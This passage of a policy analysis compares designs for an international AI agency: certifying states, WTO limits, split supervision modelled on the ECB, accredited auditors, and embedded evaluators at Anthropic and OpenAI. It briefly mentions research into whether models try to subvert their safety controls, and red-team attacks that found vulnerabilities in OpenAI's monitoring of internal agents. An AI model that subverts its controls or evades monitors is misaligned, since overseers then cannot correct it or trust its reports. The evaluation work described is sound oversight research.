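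Trager and colleagues think AI's dangers would easily satisfy the first requirement and help justify a severe restriction. They accept that the controls' contribution to safety and the lack of alternatives to them would depend on how governments designed them.

The last requirement could be a problem for certification. Suppose a careful developer in an uncertified country has a model that passes every safety test. Its government could argue that importing states should test the model rather than ban it for its origin. The importers could answer that a test on arrival reveals little about whether the developer protects the weights from thieves or will report later incidents, and that only a working regulator can check those things. That answer is convincing for a frontier model, but much less so for a car or toy whose designers merely used an uncertified model, and the widest version of the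 import ban would exclude those products too.

WTO rules favour restrictions that follow international standards, and an IAIO could set those standards. But in a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, WTO judges refused to treat a standard as international because countries could join the body behind it only by invitation. If an IAIO began as a small group, its standards would be more likely to count as international if any country that met them could join.

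Governments could also rely on the WTO's security exceptions, which allow a state to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. Although this wording seems to leave the decision to the state, a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could check whether there was a war or another emergency in international relations, as one of the exceptions requires. A friendly country's shortage of AI inspectors would be unlikely to count as such an emergency.

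In practice, a ruling might have little effect. The WTO's appeal body lost its quorum in December 2019, and since then a losing government has often been able to block a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

### Would anyone decertify the United States or China?

Critics can reasonably doubt that any IAIO would withdraw a certificate from either of the two leading powers. The Financial Action Task Force has put fairly large economies on its grey list, including Türkiye, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. But when it suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, it did not put Russia on its grey list or its black list, although many of its members had already imposed their own sanctions.

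Supporters of certification could reply that partners don't have to cut off all trade. Britain closed one air route to Egypt in 2015 but kept trading with the country. Certified states could likewise suspend one American model, or keep models from a poorly supervised country out of power grids and hospitals. These steps would cost them less than ending all trade, so they would be more likely to take them. The 2023 design would need to add such steps.

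Shortly after the suspension of Anthropic's models in June, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has a similar gap in its domestic powers.

Enforcement would also be more likely if partners could switch to a nearly equivalent model from another certified country, because they would then have far less to fear from a ban. At present the nearest substitutes for American models are often Chinese, so a group disciplining both countries at once would have few good models left. Graded penalties could still give the group some influence over both, but the critics are probably right about full decertification.

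### Software and open weights

An import ban is easiest to enforce on goods that pass through a port, but a model can cross a border as a download. Trager and colleagues admit that export controls would have to evolve before they could deal with software. Products made with an uncertified model's help are even harder to detect. In forestry, certifiers trace timber through every company that handles it, because a buyer can't tell a sustainably harvested plank from any other. A buyer also can't tell whether an uncertified model helped write a piece of code. Developers can mark digital files to show their origin, but someone who wants to hide it will not add the mark.

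Even so, a ban would affect most of the money spent on AI. A bank or car maker in a certified country would break the law by using an uncertified model, and it has auditors, employees who might report it, and a lot to lose. App stores and cloud companies are few enough for regulators to watch. Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects and can't be copied like a file.

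Open weights are a more serious gap. A developer that gives its model away has few sales for a ban to reduce, so *L* is small, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Since an agency of either design could not recall the model, it would have to act before release, through the chips and data centres that the developer needs for training. If the developer's home state refused to cooperate, the main remaining option would be a chip ban, which would slow the developer only if it had not already bought enough chips.

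### Companies that their home states protect

A company's home state could protect it from direct oversight by refusing to carry out the agency's decisions. The state could also retaliate against anyone who helped the agency. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising, and President Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs.

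The Google case also shows that a regulator will sometimes fine a company despite its home state's objections. The Commission could do so without American help because Google earns money and has property in Europe. The same would be true of an AI developer with European customers. Its home state could not protect it from losing those customers, and host states could close the data centres it uses on their territory.

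Those measures would be far less effective against a developer that works and sells almost entirely at home. A Chinese company with few customers abroad could ignore a European fine, and the agency would need the Chinese government to act against it. Certifying states has the same limit, though it would at least direct the penalty at the government protecting the company. Whether that changed the government's mind would again depend on how much trade it stood to lose and whether its partners were willing to stop trading.

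## Designs that combine the two

An agency could certify states for some purposes and oversee companies directly for others. Its founders would need to know which tasks are worth handling internationally. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) compared nine policy areas using four reasons for international action: harm that crosses borders, companies that move to escape rules, regulators of unequal ability, and incompatible national standards. They found that international governance would bring strong benefits in overseeing computing providers, marking the origin of AI-made content, evaluating models, monitoring incidents and managing risk. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, tracing training data, chip distribution and reducing bias. The Centre for Future Generations, which co-published the paper, recommends in a summary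 of the same title that those areas be handled nationally or with less international involvement.

States may not agree even when the benefits are high. Model evaluation is near the top of this list, yet the United States stopped Britain from doing it in September. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same four reasons for coordination but also lists its drawbacks: less sovereignty, less room to experiment with regulation, and long negotiations between countries with different values.

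Four designs divide the work differently.

| Design | Who checks companies | Who checks the checkers | Who punishes a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring on request | The IAIO where a state asks, national regulators elsewhere | The IAIO | The state |
| Split by importance | The agency for leading developers, national regulators for the rest | The agency oversees national regulators | The agency or the national regulator, depending on the developer |
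| Accredited auditors | Private auditors | An accreditation body | Buyers or governments that insist on a certificate |
| Second check | National regulators, and perhaps a powerful foreign state | The IAIO and the powerful state | The home state, while the powerful state can close its market |

### Monitoring on request

Trager and colleagues expect large industrial states such as the United States and China to build capable regulators, but think smaller or poorer states could not. The IAIO would therefore monitor companies for any state that asked. Its inspectors would do the technical work, and the state would impose penalties under its own law. To stay certified, the state would have to act promptly on the inspectors' findings.

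Sharing inspectors could save a lot of scarce labour. The invented state with six technical staff needed 72 person-weeks a year from specialists who could judge frontier models. Each specialist supplies 42, so the state needs two, or three to cope with a resignation. Ten such states with three specialists each would need 30. If the IAIO did the work for all ten, the 720 person-weeks would take 18 people, and a team of 20 would leave two to spare. The states would also save on computer security and on keeping their own inspectors up to date.

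The arrangement could break down after an inspection. Suppose the inspectors find that a state's only AI developer skipped a test, but the government does not want to fine the developer because it is a large employer. The IAIO cannot fine the developer itself, so it can only threaten to withdraw the state's certificate, as it would under ordinary certification.

The IAIO would also be certifying states whose monitoring it had done itself. Trager and colleagues suggest that such states might be cheaper to certify, but part of the saving could come from assessors accepting their colleagues' work without checking it. The proposal reduces this risk by separating the IAIO's certification and monitoring staff, but using outside assessors for these states would reduce it further.

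Some states might prefer help building their own regulator. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses. The IAIO could organise similar help, though a state could probably borrow inspectors sooner than it could train its own.

If the IAIO monitored companies only when a state asked, it would mostly inspect companies in small states and trust large states to monitor their own. No state would have to invite the inspectors, but one that could not afford a regulator would have little choice if it wanted a certificate. The IAIO would then know most about the companies least likely to train a frontier model, and would depend on American and Chinese regulators for information about the rest. The inspections could still help small states, since foreign buyers may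 trust international inspectors more than an unknown local regulator.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) identifies a related unfairness, that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens without real influence over decisions. It proposes matching each country's obligations to its level of development, technology and capacity to govern, as climate and trade agreements do. That would make sense for reporting duties and budget contributions but would be risky for safety tests. A dangerous model can do the same harm wherever its developer is based, and developers might move to countries with lighter duties.

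A better remedy would be for the IAIO to inspect at least one model a year in every certified state with a frontier developer, however good that state's regulator is. But this would bring back the foreign inspections that the United States and China are least willing to accept.

### A split by importance

European banking supervision sends the international inspectors to the largest institutions instead. Since November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the most important banks in the euro area, which now number about 110 and hold more than 80% of the area's banking assets. National authorities supervise roughly 2,000 smaller banks.

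A bank comes under the ECB if it meets any one of several criteria:

- Its assets exceed €30 billion.
- Its assets exceed 20% of its country's GDP and are at least €5 billion.
- It is one of the three largest banks in its country.
- It does a large share of its business across borders.
- It has requested or received money from the euro area's rescue fund.

A bank that stops meeting the criteria normally stays with the ECB until it has failed them for three years in a row, so it cannot change supervisor by shrinking briefly. Banks can also go to court. A German state-owned development bank argued that it was safe enough to stay under national supervision, and the EU's courts rejected its case in 2017 and again in 2019.

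Staff from the European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities examine each large bank together, usually led by someone from outside the bank's home country, and the ECB makes the decisions. National authorities decide most matters for smaller banks, but they follow the ECB's general instructions, and the ECB can take over the supervision of any of these banks if it thinks this necessary to keep standards consistent. The ECB also grants and withdraws the licences of all banks, including the small ones.

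For AI, the simplest equivalent of the €30 billion line would be a compute threshold. If the agency supervised every developer that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, these would mainly be American and Chinese companies, since Schwab and colleagues found none at that level in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. A rule like the one for each country's three largest banks would bring in companies such as Mistral AI and Cohere. That might make the agency look less like a device for controlling two countries, but inspectors would also have to spend time on less capable models.

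Developers should have to report planned training runs, and the agency should take over supervision before a run above the threshold begins. It could not wait for annual figures the way a bank supervisor can. Suppose a developer's largest model so far took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its next will take 2 × 10^26. If the agency looked only at completed models, the developer would remain under its national regulator throughout the run that took it over the threshold. The agency would also need the ECB's power to take over smaller cases, because a specialised biological model could be dangerous with much less compute.

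The ECB's experience with ABLV, a Latvian bank, shows how a divided system can fail. The ECB supervised ABLV because it was one of Latvia's three largest banks, but national authorities remained responsible for preventing money laundering. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV of large-scale money laundering. Customers rushed to withdraw deposits, and within two weeks the ECB declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The EU has since created a separate anti-money-laundering authority, which is due to start supervising some of the riskiest financial firms directly in 2028.

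An AI agency could make the same mistake if it tested leading models for dangerous capabilities but left the protection of their weights to national regulators. It might approve a model for release to a few trusted users, and thieves might then copy it from a badly guarded data centre. For the most important developers, one body should be responsible for both testing and security.

The euro-area governments gave the ECB these powers during a banking crisis that threatened their shared currency. The United States and China have no comparable reason to do the same. Monitoring on request would require almost nothing of them, whereas this split would give foreigners authority over the companies the two governments guard most closely.

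### Accredited private auditors

In forestry, private organisations do nearly all the checking. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets standards for sustainable wood, and more than forty certifiers audit forests and timber companies against them. One accreditation body, Assurance Services International, audits the certifiers. Certifiers can withdraw a company's certificate, and the accreditation body can withdraw a certifier's right to issue certificates. Companies' main incentive to seek certification is that buyers may pay more for certified wood.

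Private auditors could examine developers while the IAIO or another body accredited the auditors. Governments could then bar models without a certificate. A developer could choose auditors whom its own government trusted with secrets, so this design might meet less resistance than inspection by a foreign body.

But a company that can choose its auditor can also avoid a strict one. In 2020 the campaign group Earthsight reported that Ukrainian state forestry enterprises with FSC certificates had felled trees illegally. An accreditation body can discourage lenient audits by repeating some of them, provided it inspects the forest or AI model as well as the auditor's paperwork.

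In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) distinguish false certificates from accurate but useless ones. A certificate is false if the company does not meet the criteria, and useless if the criteria do not achieve the scheme's purpose. To prevent false certificates, they recommend continuous assessment, qualified assessors who collect their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing. Accreditation can enforce those conditions, but it cannot make up for poor criteria, such as a safety test with no pass mark.

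### Embedded evaluators

AI companies have begun to let in private evaluators, though no body accredits them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Altman said his company would do the same. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company with access to internal systems, instead of testing a model from outside.

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, now have desks, computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a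 redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company compares them with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike Anthropic, a bank cannot choose its examiners or end their visit.

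OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will carry out two assessments connected with OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

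In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the program falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

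Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that evidence was missing but might not learn what it was.

Even limited access can be useful. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A regulator that read only OpenAI's description of the system would probably have missed them. But the exercise did not show how many flaws remained, and nobody outside OpenAI could order the company to fix the ones it found.

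### From promises to audit laws

In the White House accord of September 2026, the companies also pledged to use independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its new assessments support that commitment. The accord is voluntary, so a company could break this pledge and dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. A legal duty prevents a developer from ending the audits when they become embarrassing, but a company that released a model every three months could release three between audits. Auditors would need to examine major models as they were released, with the annual audit covering the company's general procedures.

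California's registry of auditors could do part of an accreditation body's work, but only if officials examined auditors before listing them, inspected their later work and removed those who did it badly. If any firm could register by filling in a form, the registry would help developers find an auditor but give the public little reason to trust that auditor.

A stronger combination would include the federal agency that Amodei wants. According to The Decoder, the agency would decide whether to block a model, while qualified third parties would test it for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Specialists would do the technical work, but neither they nor their client would make the decision. In an international version, the IAIO could accredit the testers while each national regulator kept the power to block models.

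### What mutual recognition would need

If Illinois, the EU and Japan each required a separate audit, a developer might have to give three teams access to the same secrets. Under *mutual recognition*, each would accept an audit done under the others' rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies already struggle to work out which rules apply to them and which auditors to hire.

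Countries could keep different laws, but the audits would have to meet a common minimum for scope and supporting evidence. The twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied do not share a definition of the models they regulate, and a quarter of the instruments govern only one sector. An audit that satisfied one country might therefore leave out a model that another regulates.

AI regulators would also have to trust one another's auditors. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, organises peer reviews among the bodies that test products, and forbids jurisdictions to repeat the tests. Beyond peer review, AI regulators would need a way to see the redacted parts of an audit, or at least to ask the accreditation body whether those parts change the audit's conclusion. A country that withdrew a certificate would have to tell the others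 immediately.

Building this trust can take decades. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to work towards accepting each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they made little use of the agreement until they revised it in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first had to assess each EU country's inspectorate, partly by observing the EU's own audits. It recognised the last of the 28 in July 2019. In effect, the United States had certified 28 jurisdictions so that it could rely on their inspectors. Countries would need to do something similar even with private AI auditors, because they would still have to judge whoever accredited those auditors.

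*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that private bodies are the most promising route to international cooperation because they work across borders more easily than governments do. Forestry supports this argument, but governments are more likely to treat AI as a military secret. For example, an American order like the one against Anthropic in June could shut out an auditor's foreign staff.

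Financial auditing offers a more hopeful precedent. For more than a decade, China prevented the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that inspects audit firms, from fully inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Under a 2020 US law, the companies could be barred from US exchanges if China kept blocking inspections. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and in December the board said it had complete access for the first time. China can evidently accept foreign checks on private auditors when refusal would be expensive. But the inspectors were reading financial audit papers, and the companies needed American investors. A Chinese AI developer that sells mainly at home would have much less reason to cooperate.

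### A second check by a powerful state

A powerful state could run its own assessments alongside the international ones, as the United States does in aviation. Its assessors could look for a danger abroad without telling the IAIO or other governments how they knew about it.

A second check can also catch mistakes. If the IAIO wrongly approves 30% of weak regulators, and a second assessor independently makes the same mistake 30% of the time, only 9% of weak regulators will pass both checks. The benefit would be smaller if both assessors relied on the same files, since a misleading file could fool them both.

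The 2023 report warns about a further step, in which states make access to trade depend on the IAIO or a leading state monitoring individual companies. Trager and colleagues expect this to be controversial because a government would be applying its law outside its territory. They add that it might undercut the IAIO by making its certificate less desirable in itself.

In the earlier trade example, a state stood to lose $20 billion in trade without a certificate, and compliance cost it $3 billion, so it would comply if the chance of enforcement was above 0.15. Suppose $15 billion of that trade is with the United States, which now also insists on sending its own inspectors into the state's companies. If the state refuses to admit them, its certificate protects only the other $5 billion, and the chance of enforcement must be above 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, for it to comply. A state that admits the inspectors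 still needs the certificate for all $20 billion, unless the United States accepts its own inspection as a substitute. To limit this loss of incentive, the IAIO's members could agree that a national check may add to the certificate but never replace it.

A powerful state could also use its assessments to punish a rival or favour an ally. If the United States, the EU and China all ran their own assessments, a small country might have to satisfy three sets of foreign inspectors as well as the IAIO. The International Electrotechnical Commission bans duplicate testing to prevent this burden and political interference. AI regulators could instead follow the FDA's example in Europe and let a government that doubts the IAIO's audits send observers to them. The observers would see the same evidence as the auditors, and their government would find it harder to reject a certificate without giving a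 reason.
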